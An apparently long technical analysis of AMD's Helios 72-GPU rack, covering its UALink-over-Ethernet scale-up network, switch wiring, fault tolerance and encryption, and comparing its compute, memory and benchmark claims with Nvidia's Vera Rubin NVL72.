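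AMD calls this arrangement *split DMA*. It mainly helps people who write communication libraries, the software that moves data between GPUs. They can request a transfer without knowing which links lead where, because the front-end unit chooses the links. WGPs can also load from and store to another GPU directly, which suits small amounts of data.

ServeTheHome says that AMD has in effect put several dozen network controllers into each chip. They fit because they carry only memory transactions between GPUs, over short cables, so they need simpler control logic and smaller buffers than a full network card.

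#### Small frames and lost frames

Memory requests are often small, which makes ordinary Ethernet wasteful. The usual Ethernet and internet headers total 34 bytes, which is 35 percent of a frame carrying 64 bytes of data but 6 percent of one carrying 512 bytes. Vaidya compares several shorter headers against a baseline of 8 bytes, which would take up 11 percent of the smaller frame. A chip can also pack several requests into one frame. AMD's figure of 1.8 terabytes per second is the rate before headers are subtracted, so the amount left for useful data depends on the size of the transfers.

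The network also has to deliver every frame, because a load that never returns can stall a program. Vaidya describes two additions to Ethernet for this purpose. With *credit-based flow control*, the receiving end of a link reports its free buffer space to the sender, which transmits only when there is room, so a switch's buffers can't overflow. With *link-level retry*, the sender numbers its frames and keeps copies. If a frame arrives damaged, the receiver reports its number, and the sender resends that frame and every frame after it.

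Resending everything after a damaged frame uses a lot of bandwidth between racks but little inside one. A signal takes about 20 nanoseconds to travel along a two-metre cable and back, and a 400-gigabit link sends only about a kilobyte in that time. The link would have to resend that kilobyte and whatever else it sent while the chips checked the frame. AMD promises flow control and recovery from brief faults without lost packets, but doesn't specify whether Helios uses these exact methods.

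### The arithmetic of 260 terabytes per second

Each of the 36 links has two lanes, and each lane carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction:

36 × 2 × 200 ÷ 8 = 1,800 gigabytes per second each way

Adding both directions gives AMD's 3.6 terabytes per second, and 72 GPUs bring the total to 259.2, which AMD rounds to 260.

The GPUs can move at most half of that total between them, or 129.6 terabytes (just over a petabit) per second. At that rate, they could exchange the entire contents of the rack's HBM in about a quarter of a second.

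The MI355X has seven links of 153 gigabytes per second, which add up to 1.07 terabytes per second in both directions. Helios provides 3.4 times as much bandwidth per GPU. In an eight-GPU MI355X server, each link leads to a different GPU, so a pair communicating directly can use only one. In Helios, any pair can use all 36 links, which gives it 23 times as much bandwidth.

This flexibility is the first of three reasons AMD gives for sending all traffic through switches. Wiring every GPU directly to the other 71 would take 2,556 links, about as many as Helios has. But each link would have only a seventy-first of a GPU's bandwidth, or 25 gigabytes per second each way, and most links would be idle whenever a program used only a few GPUs. AMD's other two reasons are that all routes have the same speed and delay, which makes work easier to schedule, and that every connection gets the same protection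 against faults.

### Twelve switches with a link to every GPU

The rack has six switch trays with two switches each. Every GPU has 36 links, three to each of the 12 switches.

| | One GPU | One switch | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links of 400 Gb/s | 36 | 216 | 2,592 |
| Lanes of 200 Gb/s | 72 | 432 | 5,184 |
| Rate in each direction | 1.8 TB/s | 10.8 TB/s | 129.6 TB/s |
| Both directions added | 3.6 TB/s | 21.6 TB/s | 259.2 TB/s |

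Chips and Cheese lists 432 links per switch instead of 216 because it counts lanes. Every switch connects to every GPU, so a frame never needs to pass through a second switch, and the rack effectively has 12 separate networks.

In a post about Helios's networks, AMD describes each GPU's connections as 18 "stations" across separate switch trays. Two links per station would give the right total of 36, with three stations for each tray. The simplest wiring that fits both descriptions would run one link from each station to each of the tray's two switches.

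Every lane needs a pair of wires for each direction, so the four cable cartridges at the back of the rack contain 10,368 pairs. Each compute tray connects to 576 pairs and each switch tray to 1,728.

Electrical signals at 200 gigabits per second fade quickly, especially on circuit boards. AMD therefore uses *flyover* cables, which carry the fastest signals above the board instead of through it. It also uses *retimers*, small chips that receive a weakened signal and send out a clean copy. In its technical introduction, AMD presents the retimers as a safety margin against ageing, temperature and small differences between racks. They add parts, but AMD argues that customers often care more about reliability than the number of parts.

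### Broadcom's chip in HPE's tray

Each switch is a Broadcom Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet chip with 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, or 102.4 terabits per second in total. Helios uses 432 of each chip's lanes for GPUs, which leaves 80.

With six lanes per GPU, one switch chip could serve at most 85 GPUs, so the present wiring couldn't support a much larger domain. The same chip could serve 256 GPUs if each GPU had only one link to each switch, but the machine would then need 36 switches, and copper cables would probably be too short to reach them all. Vaidya gives 128, 256 and more than 512 processors as possible sizes for single-layer networks of these switches.

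HPE, an American maker of servers and network equipment, announced a switch for Helios on 2 December 2025 (HPE, 2025), a month before Su showed the rack at CES. It had bought the network company Juniper earlier that year. Broadcom supplies the chip and designed the switch with HPE, which provides the Juniper hardware and software. ITPro's *HPE unveils a raft of new networking products for AI workloads* (2026) describes the switch, called the QFX5252, as a module made specifically for Helios.

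HPE exhibited the switch tray in June 2026. *204.8T of switching capacity per tray in the AMD Helios AI rack* (2026), a blog post about the display, reports that each tray has two Tomahawk 6 chips with a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits per second. The GPUs in a Helios rack can use 172.8 terabits per second of that capacity. The post also describes heavy bundles of optical fibre as the main difficulty for installers. AMD says the links between GPUs and switches are all copper, so the fibres most likely belong to the scale-out network.

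### Losing a link, a switch or a tray

Each rack has 2,592 links, and some will fail while the rack is in use. Vaidya rates the fault tolerance of scale-up networks in general as low, and calls faults "very disruptive" because the processors depend on each other so closely. AMD's technical introduction gives the bandwidth lost in three kinds of failure, and each loss follows from the number of links.

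| Failure | Share of a GPU's links | AMD's figure | Bandwidth left per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 of 36 (2.8%) | about 3% | 3.5 TB/s |
| One switch | 3 of 36 (8.3%) | about 8% | 3.3 TB/s |
| One switch tray | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | about 17% | 3.0 TB/s |

A broken link directly affects one GPU, while a failed switch or tray reduces bandwidth for all 72. This difference often matters little in training, because the other GPUs have to wait for the slowest one.

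The effect on a program's running time is harder to predict. With a sixth of the bandwidth gone, transfers take 20 percent longer. A program that spends 30 percent of its time waiting for transfers would then run 6 percent longer, while one that transfers data during calculations might hardly slow down. AMD's percentages describe only the links that remain, not measured program performance after a failure.

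#### Two speeds of rerouting

When one link fails, DMA transfers reroute automatically. The front-end unit already chooses links for the pieces of each transfer, so it can leave out the broken one. Traffic that WGPs send directly takes longer to adjust. A program called AMD Fabric Manager needs about a second to rebalance it, probably because direct loads and stores follow a fixed assignment of addresses to links, which the program has to change.

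A second is a long time for a GPU, which could send 1.8 terabytes in that time. AMD promises that communication continues after a failure, with limited loss of bandwidth, but doesn't say whether direct loads and stores through the broken link pause during that second or only slow down. It also doesn't say how long rebalancing takes after the loss of a whole switch or tray. A one-second pause would be a minor annoyance to a chatbot user, but software that needs a response within a fixed time might have to treat it as a failure.

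The manager and the switches' operating system record each rerouting, so an operator can find out why a rack has slowed down. Without these records, a few broken links could slow the rack for months before anyone noticed.

### Virtual pods and encrypted links

Fabric Manager can also divide the rack into *virtual pods*, or vPods, groups of compute trays that can't reach each other's memory. A cloud company might create three pods for three customers:

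| Compute trays | GPUs | Shared HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 13.8 TB |
| 6 | 24 | 10.4 TB |
| 4 | 16 | 6.9 TB |

AMD says that the pods can run different jobs without losing performance, which is plausible given the wiring. Each GPU has its own ports on all 12 switches, so it keeps its full 3.6 terabytes per second in a pod of any size. Two pods share the switch chips but none of the cables. The trays in a pod don't have to be adjacent, because every GPU is one switch away from every other.

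When a GPU or compute tray fails, rerouting can't help because the failed part held some of the model. However, only the job in the affected pod has to restart. With the pods in the table, a failure in the smallest pod would leave the other 56 GPUs working normally.

The switches keep the pods apart, so a mistake in their settings could expose one customer's data to another. AMD therefore offers optional encryption of the links. A circuit in each UALoE interface encrypts data with AES-256-GCM, a widely used standard with a 256-bit key. It also attaches to each encrypted message a short tag calculated from the contents and the key. The receiving GPU repeats the calculation, and the tags won't match if anyone has changed the data in transit. The switches need only the address in the header, so they can forward the data without being able to decrypt it.

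This extends confidential computing from one GPU to many. A customer's virtual machine can use several GPUs, and the traffic between them stays secret even from the rack's operator. AMD promises high performance with encryption on but doesn't publish how much encryption reduces it. Full-length tags take up 16 bytes each, which matters little for large transfers but noticeably more for small ones.

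### UALink with and without Ethernet

Until now, the best-known way to join a rack of GPUs has been NVLink, a proprietary technology from Nvidia, which sells both the GPUs and the switches. SemiAnalysis' *UALink* describes UALink as the rest of the industry's alternative to NVLink, an open standard that would let other companies build similar racks. The companies behind it formed the UALink Consortium, which released version 1.0 in April 2025.

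Native UALink borrows only the lowest layer of Ethernet, which turns bits into electrical signals. According to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025), the two layers above it are unique to UALink. One defines the reads and writes, and the other packages them and resends any that arrive damaged. This traffic lacks the headers an Ethernet switch needs to forward it. Each accelerator has a 10-bit ID, so a native UALink network can have up to 1,024 accelerators.

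UALoE instead puts the memory transactions into Ethernet frames, which an Ethernet switch can forward without interpreting their contents. The drawbacks are a longer header and a switch that is not specialized for this job. Helios uses native UALink only for the short connections between its GPUs and their network cards, where there is no switch.

Other companies are also adapting Ethernet for scale-up networks. Broadcom's *Scale Up Ethernet Framework* describes a similar way to carry memory transactions, normally through a single switch. Vaidya places UALoE and Broadcom's scheme at the same level of the network, as alternatives that can use the same kinds of links. ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) sits one level below them and provides a compact header for directing frames to the right processor. AMD's technical introduction lists ESUN among the technologies for links between racks,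 but ESUN's name and Vaidya's diagram both place it inside the scale-up network. AMD supports ESUN but hasn't said whether Helios's frames use the ESUN header.

#### Why the first racks use Ethernet

AMD presents Ethernet as the better choice because it offers high bandwidth, many ports per switch, mature products and many suppliers. Timing was a more pressing reason, since Helios needed switches in 2026 and no native UALink switch was ready. The UALink consortium had published version 2.0 of the standard by April 2026, before any chips for version 1.0 had shipped. Tomahawk 6 was already available, and HPE had been planning around it since at least December 2025.

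The prospects for native UALink switches have worsened since then. Marvell, an American chip company, offered customers designs for UALink accelerators and switches in 2025. In January 2026 it bought XConn, which makes switches for other kinds of links, for $540 million, partly to strengthen its UALink work, according to The Next Platform's *Upscale AI Nabs Cash To Forge “SkyHammer” Scale Up Fabric Switch*. By December it had cancelled its native UALink switches. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Marvell will concentrate on UALoE and other Ethernet products. Its chief executive repeated the industry saying "Ethernet always wins" on a call with investors.

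Other companies are still developing scale-up switches. Upscale AI, an Nvidia-backed start-up, called its design SkyHammer in January, and by October its scale-up chip was called SkyFabriX. *Nvidia-backed Upscale takes on AI networking silos with Token Fabric* (Kerner, 2026) describes a product that combines this chip with Nvidia's Ethernet equipment for links between racks. Astera Labs, which supports UALink, is producing a 320-lane scale-up switch, but it uses PCIe. Native UALink switches still seem unlikely to reach customers' racks soon.

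Shilov's article goes further and describes UALink as about to be supplanted. That is too strong if it includes UALoE, which Marvell is keeping. The cancellation does not affect Helios in the short term because its racks never depended on native UALink switches, but it makes a later move from Ethernet to native UALink less likely.

### What Ethernet may cost in speed

In *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, Shilov (June 2026) warned that Ethernet's downsides could limit Helios's performance. Supporters of native UALink have made a similar case. Converge Digest's *Hot Interconnects UALink for Rack-Scale AI Interconnects* argues that a purpose-built link avoids Ethernet's overhead and has more predictable delays. Nvidia's NVLink switches can also do some of the arithmetic themselves, which Helios's Ethernet switches apparently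 cannot.

#### Delay

Latency matters a great deal when GPUs exchange small results thousands of times a second. Sending 16 kilobytes at 1.8 terabytes per second takes only 9 nanoseconds, so nearly all the time is spent passing through the switch and the interfaces at either end. Latency hardly matters for the 36-megabyte read described earlier, because transferring that much data takes 20 microseconds anyway.

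If a trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 is divided evenly among all 72 GPUs to generate text for one user, each GPU holds 7.4 gigabytes of weights and takes 0.32 milliseconds to read them. If the model has 100 layers and the GPUs exchange results twice per layer, each extra quarter of a microsecond per exchange adds 0.05 milliseconds, or 16 percent of the reading time. With many users, the delay matters less because each exchange carries more data and the GPUs can do other work during it.

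AMD and HPE both describe the network as low-latency, but neither gives a figure. The nearest published measurement is Vaidya's, for another Broadcom chip, Tomahawk Ultra. A frame passes through that chip in less than 250 nanoseconds on every port, with an error-correction code that is lighter and faster than the usual one. A read crosses the switch twice, so such a chip would add at most half a microsecond to each read. Helios uses Tomahawk 6, which may well be slower, because Broadcom designed Tomahawk Ultra specifically for low latency.

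AMD's choice of the larger chip is understandable, because Tomahawk Ultra has half the capacity. A Helios rack would need at least 21 Tomahawk Ultras instead of 12 of the larger chips, with more trays and more complicated wiring. AMD probably gave up some speed on small messages for a simpler rack, but nobody outside the companies involved can say how much until someone publishes a measurement.

#### Adding up in the switch

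Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic concerns all-reduce and similar operations. Suppose each of the 72 GPUs has an array of 100 megabytes to add to the others. Without help from the switches, a common method has two stages:

1. Each GPU adds up one seventy-second of the array. It receives that part from the other 71 GPUs and sends them the parts that they are adding.
2. Each GPU sends its finished part to the other 71.

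Each GPU sends almost 99 megabytes in each stage, or 197 in total, which takes at least 110 microseconds. If the switches do the adding, each GPU sends its 100 megabytes once and receives the sum at the same time, which takes about 56 microseconds. This nearly halves the time, which is consistent with Converge Digest's *Astera Labs Ships 320-Lane Scorpio Fabric Switch for AI Scale-Up Clusters*, which reports that computing in the switch can double the speed of such operations.

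Neither AMD's white paper nor Vaidya's slides mention this function in Helios's switches, so the GPUs presumably do all the adding. That is a disadvantage for training and for models whose layers are split across many GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models also spend much of their time sending pieces of text to the GPUs that hold the right experts. Adding in the switch doesn't help with that, but a switch that can copy data to several GPUs might.

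#### The defence of Ethernet

AMD responds to concerns about latency by saying that UALoE is much leaner than the Ethernet in an ordinary data centre. Its interfaces handle only memory transactions, and each frame passes through only one switch. Vaidya likewise argues that critics are wrong to compare scale-up networks with "commodity Ethernet", because flow control, link-level retry and shorter headers have removed many of Ethernet's old weaknesses.

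Ethernet has the stronger case on bandwidth. In Vaidya's charts, Broadcom's switches match proprietary scale-up links at 200 gigabits per second per lane, and Tomahawk 6 has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, against 28.8 for the largest proprietary switch shown. Broadcom sells these chips and chose the comparison, but the capacity advantage is real and lets AMD connect 72 GPUs with only 12 of them. It doesn't make up for the switches' inability to do arithmetic, which AMD's published material doesn't address.

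### One switch design in an open network

HPE describes UALoE as an open standard and says its switch "minimizes vendor lock-in". This is partly true for the switch, because any equipment maker can buy the Tomahawk 6 chip, and HPE's tray runs SONiC, an open-source switch operating system that many cloud companies use. A competitor could build another tray that fits the rack.

In practice, there is little choice of switch tray. The only one that HPE and Broadcom have described is the QFX5252, which is made for Helios and has no obvious use elsewhere. A replacement would need the same connectors, the same cooling and chips with at least 432 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, which few companies can make. For now, a fault or shortage at Broadcom would affect Helios much as a problem with Nvidia's switches would affect Nvidia's racks.

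AMD's Fabric Manager sets up the links and pods, and AMD's *What Is AI Networking?* lists a separate AMD Fabric Operating System for the switches. It isn't clear how that operating system relates to the SONiC on HPE's tray. It may be a version of SONiC, or customers may be able to choose between the two.

The links also use AMD's own Infinity Fabric protocol, according to its white paper, so they are less vendor-neutral than the name UALink over Ethernet suggests. An Ethernet switch can forward the frames, but another company's accelerator would have to be able to process the transactions inside them. ServeTheHome notes that UALink could in principle let customers mix accelerators from different makers, but that nobody does so yet. Helios customers may eventually be able to choose between switch suppliers, but every GPU on the network will still have to come from AMD.

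## What the claim of three exaflops means and how it compares

The finished chip hardly changed AMD's January promise of "up to 3 AI exaflops". Each MI455X has a peak of 40.26 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, so the rack's total is:

72 × 40.26 = 2,899 petaflops, or 2.9 exaflops

AMD (2026) gave the figure of three exaflops at the July launch, along with 1.4 exaflops for 8-bit numbers. Performance falls quickly as the numbers use more bits.

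| Format | One GPU | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (MXFP4), matrix | 40.26 petaflops | 2.90 exaflops |
| 8-bit (MXFP8), matrix | 20.13 petaflops | 1.45 exaflops |
| 16-bit, matrix | 5.03 petaflops | 0.36 exaflops |
| 32-bit, vector | 0.315 petaflops | 0.023 exaflops |
| 64-bit | 0.005 petaflops | 0.0004 exaflops |

All of these are *dense* rates, without structured sparsity. A company that trains its model with 16-bit numbers has an eighth of the headline figure available.

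The last row matters because "exaflop" has an older meaning, based on 64-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first to pass one exaflop on that test in 2022. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and an MXFP4 number has two, so a 64-bit multiplication takes much more work. Even at peak speed, reaching one 64-bit exaflop would take about 2,800 Helios racks. With the MI430X, AMD's chip for scientific computing, it would take about 3,500 GPUs, or fewer than 50 racks' worth.

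Frontier's exaflop was also a measured result. The nearest equivalent for Helios is AMD's measurement of 20 petaflops on one MI455X at 4 bits, which would come to 1.44 exaflops for the 72 GPUs in a rack. According to StorageReview, AMD acknowledged at the launch that it had used the matrix shape that best suits the chip. Ordinary work will be slower, and a rack also loses time to communication between GPUs. About 1.4 exaflops is therefore a generous estimate of what the rack can do with 4-bit numbers today, though better software may raise that figure.

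### When the GPU runs out of data

The roughly 1,700 operations that the MI455X can do for each byte it reads are the balance point between its arithmetic and its memory:

40.26 × 10^15 ÷ (23.3 × 10^12) = 1,728 operations per byte

A program is limited by memory if it does fewer operations per byte than the balance point, and by the arithmetic units if it does more. The balance point differs for each number format and is easier to picture as the number of times the GPU must use each parameter after reading it.

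| Format | Operations per byte | Parameters in one byte | Uses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,728 | 2 | 432 |
| 8-bit | 864 | 1 | 432 |
| 16-bit | 216 | ½ | 216 |

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubles the arithmetic rate and halves the data, so a program stays on the same side of the balance point and can run up to twice as fast, whether arithmetic or memory limits it. At AMD's measured rates of 20 petaflops and 20 terabytes per second, the balance point for 4-bit numbers falls to 1,000 operations per byte, or 250 uses of each number. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the chip less than its specifications suggest, but only because the arithmetic rate falls further short of its peak than the bandwidth does.

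#### A trillion parameters on two GPUs

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 531 gigabytes in MXFP4, including the scale factors. Two MI455X GPUs together have 864 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold it with 333 gigabytes to spare. Suppose the model is *dense*, which here means that it uses all its parameters for every token (a word or a piece of one).

To write one token for one user, the two GPUs must read all 531 gigabytes, which takes 11.4 milliseconds at their combined memory bandwidth of 46.6 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or 2 trillion operations, which the GPUs can do in 0.025 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about 0.2 percent of the time.

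Using all 72 GPUs doesn't change that percentage, because it speeds up the reading and the arithmetic by the same factor.

More users do change it, because the GPUs can read a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token.

| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 ms | 88 | 88 | 0.2% |
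| 32 | 11.4 ms | 88 | 2,800 | 7% |
| 256 | 11.4 ms | 88 | 22,500 | 56% |
| 459 | 11.4 ms | 88 | 40,300 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 24.8 ms | 40 | 40,300 | 100% |

Up to 459 users, adding another barely slows the answers for everyone else. Beyond that, total output stops growing and each added user slows everyone's answers. The threshold is higher than 432 because the GPUs also have to read the scale factors.

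The table leaves out the KV cache. Users can share the model's parameters but not their caches, so the GPUs have to read every cache separately. Shan and colleagues estimate that 8,192 tokens of text take up about 290 megabytes in DeepSeek-R1, a large open model. If the trillion-parameter model needs the same amount per token, 459 conversations of about 20,000 tokens would fill the remaining 333 gigabytes. The GPUs would then have to read all 864 gigabytes to add one token to each conversation, and total output would drop to about 24,800 tokens per second, 61 percent of the arithmetic limit.

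AMD's extra memory helps most in this case. Two of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes each, could also hold the model, but the remaining 45 gigabytes would fit only about 62 of the same conversations. Across a whole rack, the model takes up a small share of the memory, so AMD's advantage falls to about one and a half times as many conversations.

#### Why experts make it harder

Most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Shan and colleagues report that recent ones have up to 512 experts, which are small networks within the model, but use only four to ten for each token.

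A trillion-parameter model with 384 experts might use eight per token. Ignoring the parts that every token passes through, a single user benefits greatly because the GPUs need to read only a forty-eighth of the parameters. But with many users, different tokens go to different experts, so each expert receives only a forty-eighth of the traffic. The GPUs therefore need to serve about 22,000 users at once to use each parameter 459 times.

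At 290 megabytes each, 22,000 caches take up 6.4 of a Helios rack's 31 terabytes of memory. Reading them takes 3.8 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic on the parameters takes 0.32 milliseconds. Attention also needs some arithmetic, but a rack that mainly generates text with such a model will leave most of its 2.9 exaflops unused.

The peak matters much more during *prefill*, when the model reads a prompt and can process all its tokens together. With a 32,000-token document, a dense model uses each parameter 32,000 times for each time it is read from memory. In a model with 384 experts, the average is 667 uses, which is still above the balance point. For the dense model on two GPUs, the arithmetic would take 0.8 seconds at peak and about 1.6 seconds at the rate AMD measured. Training also handles very large batches, so it can keep the arithmetic units busy if it uses the same short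 number format as the peak figure.

Many operators now run prefill and text generation on separate groups of GPUs so that neither slows down the other. They can then size each group to suit their traffic, but they must send every conversation's KV cache from one group to the other.

### Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72 on paper

Helios's direct competitor is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs in one rack. The table multiplies the makers' per-GPU specifications by 72 where necessary. The Nvidia figures come from StorageReview and Tom's Hardware, except for the 64-bit rate, which is calculated from AMD's statement that its MI430X is 8.7 times as fast as Rubin at 64 bits.

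| One rack | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak, dense | 2.90 exaflops | 2.52 exaflops | 15% more |
| 8-bit peak | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | 15% more |
| 16-bit peak | 0.36 exaflops | 0.29 exaflops | 26% more |
| 32-bit peak, vector | 22.7 petaflops | 9.4 petaflops | 2.4 times |
| 32-bit peak, matrix | 22.7 petaflops | 28.8 petaflops | 21% less |
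| 64-bit peak | 0.4 petaflops | about 2.4 petaflops | 85% less |
| GPU memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% more |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 1.68 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s | 6% more |
| Scale-up, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | equal |
| Scale-out, both directions | 43.2 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s | 50% more |
| CPUs | 18 | 36 | half as many |
| Scale-up switch chips | 12 | 36 | a third as many |
| Width | double | single | twice as wide |

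The MI455X leads in raw computing power for the formats most AI models use, but not for 32-bit matrix arithmetic or 64-bit numbers, which few Helios buyers will care about. StorageReview's conclusion that it leads "across the board" is too broad.

AMD's most solid advantage is memory capacity, because a model either fits in memory or it doesn't. The scale-out advantage is the weakest, because it disappears with two network cards per GPU, the number that Shan and colleagues expect most customers to choose. Even then, Helios would have a more direct route to the network. StorageReview, citing SemiAnalysis, explains that Nvidia's network cards connect to the CPU, so data leaving a Rubin GPU must pass through the Vera CPU and compete with other traffic there.

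Nvidia's system is better on some less prominent specifications. Its CPU link is several times faster, and because it has more switches, losing a switch tray reduces each GPU's bandwidth by a ninth instead of a sixth. Its rack is also half as wide, so it provides 2.52 exaflops per standard rack width, compared with 1.45 for Helios, although data centres usually run out of electricity before floor space.

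#### Fifteen percent ahead or nineteen percent behind

AMD's claim of 15 percent more 4-bit performance compares 40.26 petaflops per GPU with 35 for Nvidia's Rubin, which the claim's footnote specifies as the "NVFP4 Dense" rate. But Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops per Rubin GPU for inference, which would put Rubin ahead.

| Nvidia rate | One Rubin GPU | 72 GPUs | Helios's 2.90 exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
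| Dense | 35 petaflops | 2.52 exaflops | 15% more |
| Inference | 50 petaflops | 3.60 exaflops | 19% less |

Nvidia attributes the higher rate to *adaptive compression*, hardware that reduces the work when the data allow it. The gain depends on how often a real model's data allow it, so the rate isn't directly comparable with AMD's, which applies to any data. AMD was right to compare dense rates, which is fairer, but Nvidia's rack could still outperform AMD's for a customer whose models compress well on Rubin.

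Amir (2026), in *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, gives AMD the lead in computing only for individual GPUs. This is puzzling because both racks have 72 GPUs, so a lead per GPU would carry over to the rack if both were measured at the same rate. The comparison probably uses the dense rate for the GPUs and the inference rate for the racks.

Before AMD claimed a lead, its comparison in TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* put Helios and Vera Rubin level at 4 and 8 bits. AMD's figure for its own hardware has since risen only from 40 to 40.26 petaflops, so the claimed lead must come mainly from a change in the figure it uses for Nvidia. AMD now also advertises a 26 percent lead in "AI performance" on its product page. That lead is at 16 bits, the common AI format that most favors Helios.

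The number formats also complicate the comparison. Nvidia's NVFP4 has finer scale factors than standard MXFP4, so an operation in NVFP4 generally preserves more accuracy. AMD didn't tell StorageReview's reporter which kind of scale it used to measure 20 petaflops. StorageReview suggests comparing tokens per second at equal accuracy instead. That is sensible, because a 15 percent difference between peaks means little when one of the chips has so far reached only half its peak.

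### AMD's forecast for Kimi K2 Thinking

In July, AMD claimed that Helios delivers up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin NVL72. The claim is based on performance estimates rather than tests of either rack. AMD's engineers estimated Helios's output on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI, and compared it with modelled figures that Nvidia had published for its own rack. Each simulated request had 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output.

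AMD calculated the output at three levels of *interactivity*, the speed at which each user receives text. Operators can lower this speed to produce more text in total. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison*, each older MI355X GPU produces 2,657 tokens per second when each user gets 35, but 2,050 when each gets 57. Comparing systems at several speeds is therefore better than choosing one, and AMD claims the lead at all three.

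StorageReview puts AMD's lead in output at 10 to 15 percent more tokens per second per GPU. For that to become the claimed 30 percent more tokens per dollar, an hour on an AMD GPU has to cost about 12 to 15 percent less than an hour on Nvidia's. AMD's footnote refers to projected hourly prices "based on market conditions", so roughly half of the claimed advantage is a forecast about prices, and Nvidia could remove that part by lowering its own.

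The simulated requests may also differ from a customer's. For a new benchmark called AgentX, SemiAnalysis collected about three months of its own staff's work with coding agents. Shan and colleagues report that the median request had 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens, and that a cache with unlimited storage would already have held 99.2 percent of the input. Output made up a fifth of the tokens in AMD's model but only about 0.3 percent in a typical request of this kind.

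Work like that depends on storing enormous caches and fetching them quickly. Helios has more GPU memory for them but a slower link to the CPU's memory, which holds any overflow. AMD's model can't predict which difference would matter more.

### The DeepSeek-R1 measurement

AMD published a measured result for Helios on 12 November 2026. In an October test, the MI455X generated 21,333 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1. Peddie and ServerNews report that this is up to 30 percent more than Vera Rubin.

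The test followed MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons. In its Closed division, companies run the same models under the same rules so that the results reflect their hardware and software. According to StorageReview's guide to an earlier round, the main scenarios are *Offline*, which supplies all the questions at once and measures total output; *Server*, which adds limits on delay; and *Interactive*, which tightens those limits.

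For Nvidia, AMD used entry 6.1-0106 from MLPerf's September round, version 6.1. Nvidia lists a DeepSeek-R1 result of 1,183,327 tokens per second for a Vera Rubin rack:

1,183,327 ÷ 72 = 16,435 tokens per second per GPU

AMD's result is 29.8 percent higher, so the claim matches the published number. The result is also the best evidence so far that Helios can outperform Nvidia's rack on work that customers do, because AMD got it by running a real model on physical chips.

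Peddie points out that AMD ran the test itself and didn't submit it to MLPerf, which has rules on accuracy as well as speed. Nvidia's entry had to keep 99 percent of the 16-bit model's accuracy on 4,388 questions. AMD may well have met the same standard, but other companies haven't been able to check its settings, as they can with a formal submission.

#### What the Offline test leaves out

Offline is the scenario least like a chatbot, because no user is waiting and the operator can choose whatever batch size produces the most text. StorageReview reported that in the previous MLPerf round, four racks of Nvidia's GB300, the generation before Vera Rubin, produced 2,494,310 tokens per second in the Offline scenario and 1,555,110 in Server. Server's delay limits reduced their output by 38 percent. AMD hasn't published a Server or Interactive result for the MI455X, and its lead could be larger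 or smaller in those scenarios.

DeepSeek-R1 is also a convenient model for the MI455X. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 356 gigabytes in MXFP4, so a single MI455X can just hold it, with limited room for caches, while a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes can't. AMD could in principle have run a separate copy on each of the 72 GPUs, with no data exchanged between them. Neither Peddie nor ServerNews describes how AMD divided the model, so the result may depend heavily on the GPU and very little on the scale-up network.

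The result fits the earlier arithmetic about experts. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, which requires about 74 billion operations. At 21,333 tokens per second, that makes 1.6 petaflops, or 4 percent of the MI455X's peak. Attention and processing the prompts add to this, but the GPU clearly wasn't close to its arithmetic limit. The same calculation for Vera Rubin gives 3.5 percent of its peak. AMD's 15 percent lead in peak arithmetic therefore probably doesn't explain its 30 percent lead in output. Its larger memory, which allows larger batches, is a more likely reason.

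AMD cites memory bandwidth as an explanation. It claimed 6 percent more than Vera Rubin in July and 20 percent more in November, though its own bandwidth hadn't changed. The November figure is right only if the Rubin GPUs in the comparison had about 19.4 terabytes per second each instead of 22. Nvidia may have tested a slower version, or AMD may have used a different source. ServerNews also reports that AMD claimed more scale-up bandwidth than Vera Rubin, but both systems are rated at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU.

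#### Other results from the September round

Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) identifies the September round as the first to include Vera Rubin. AMD entered its previous GPU, the MI355X, in a cluster of 512. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that this cluster came first on DeepSeek-R1 in the Offline and Server scenarios. Nvidia's largest entry had 288 GPUs, so the ranking mainly reflects cluster size.

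The round also shows how much a comparison depends on the choice of test. HardverFokusz.hu puts Vera Rubin 95 percent ahead of the GB300. Nvidia's listed results on DeepSeek-R1 work out to a 75 percent lead per GPU, and Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput. Since the ratio between two Nvidia generations ranges from 1.75 to 3.7, a single 30 percent lead over a competitor isn't enough to rank the racks for every use.

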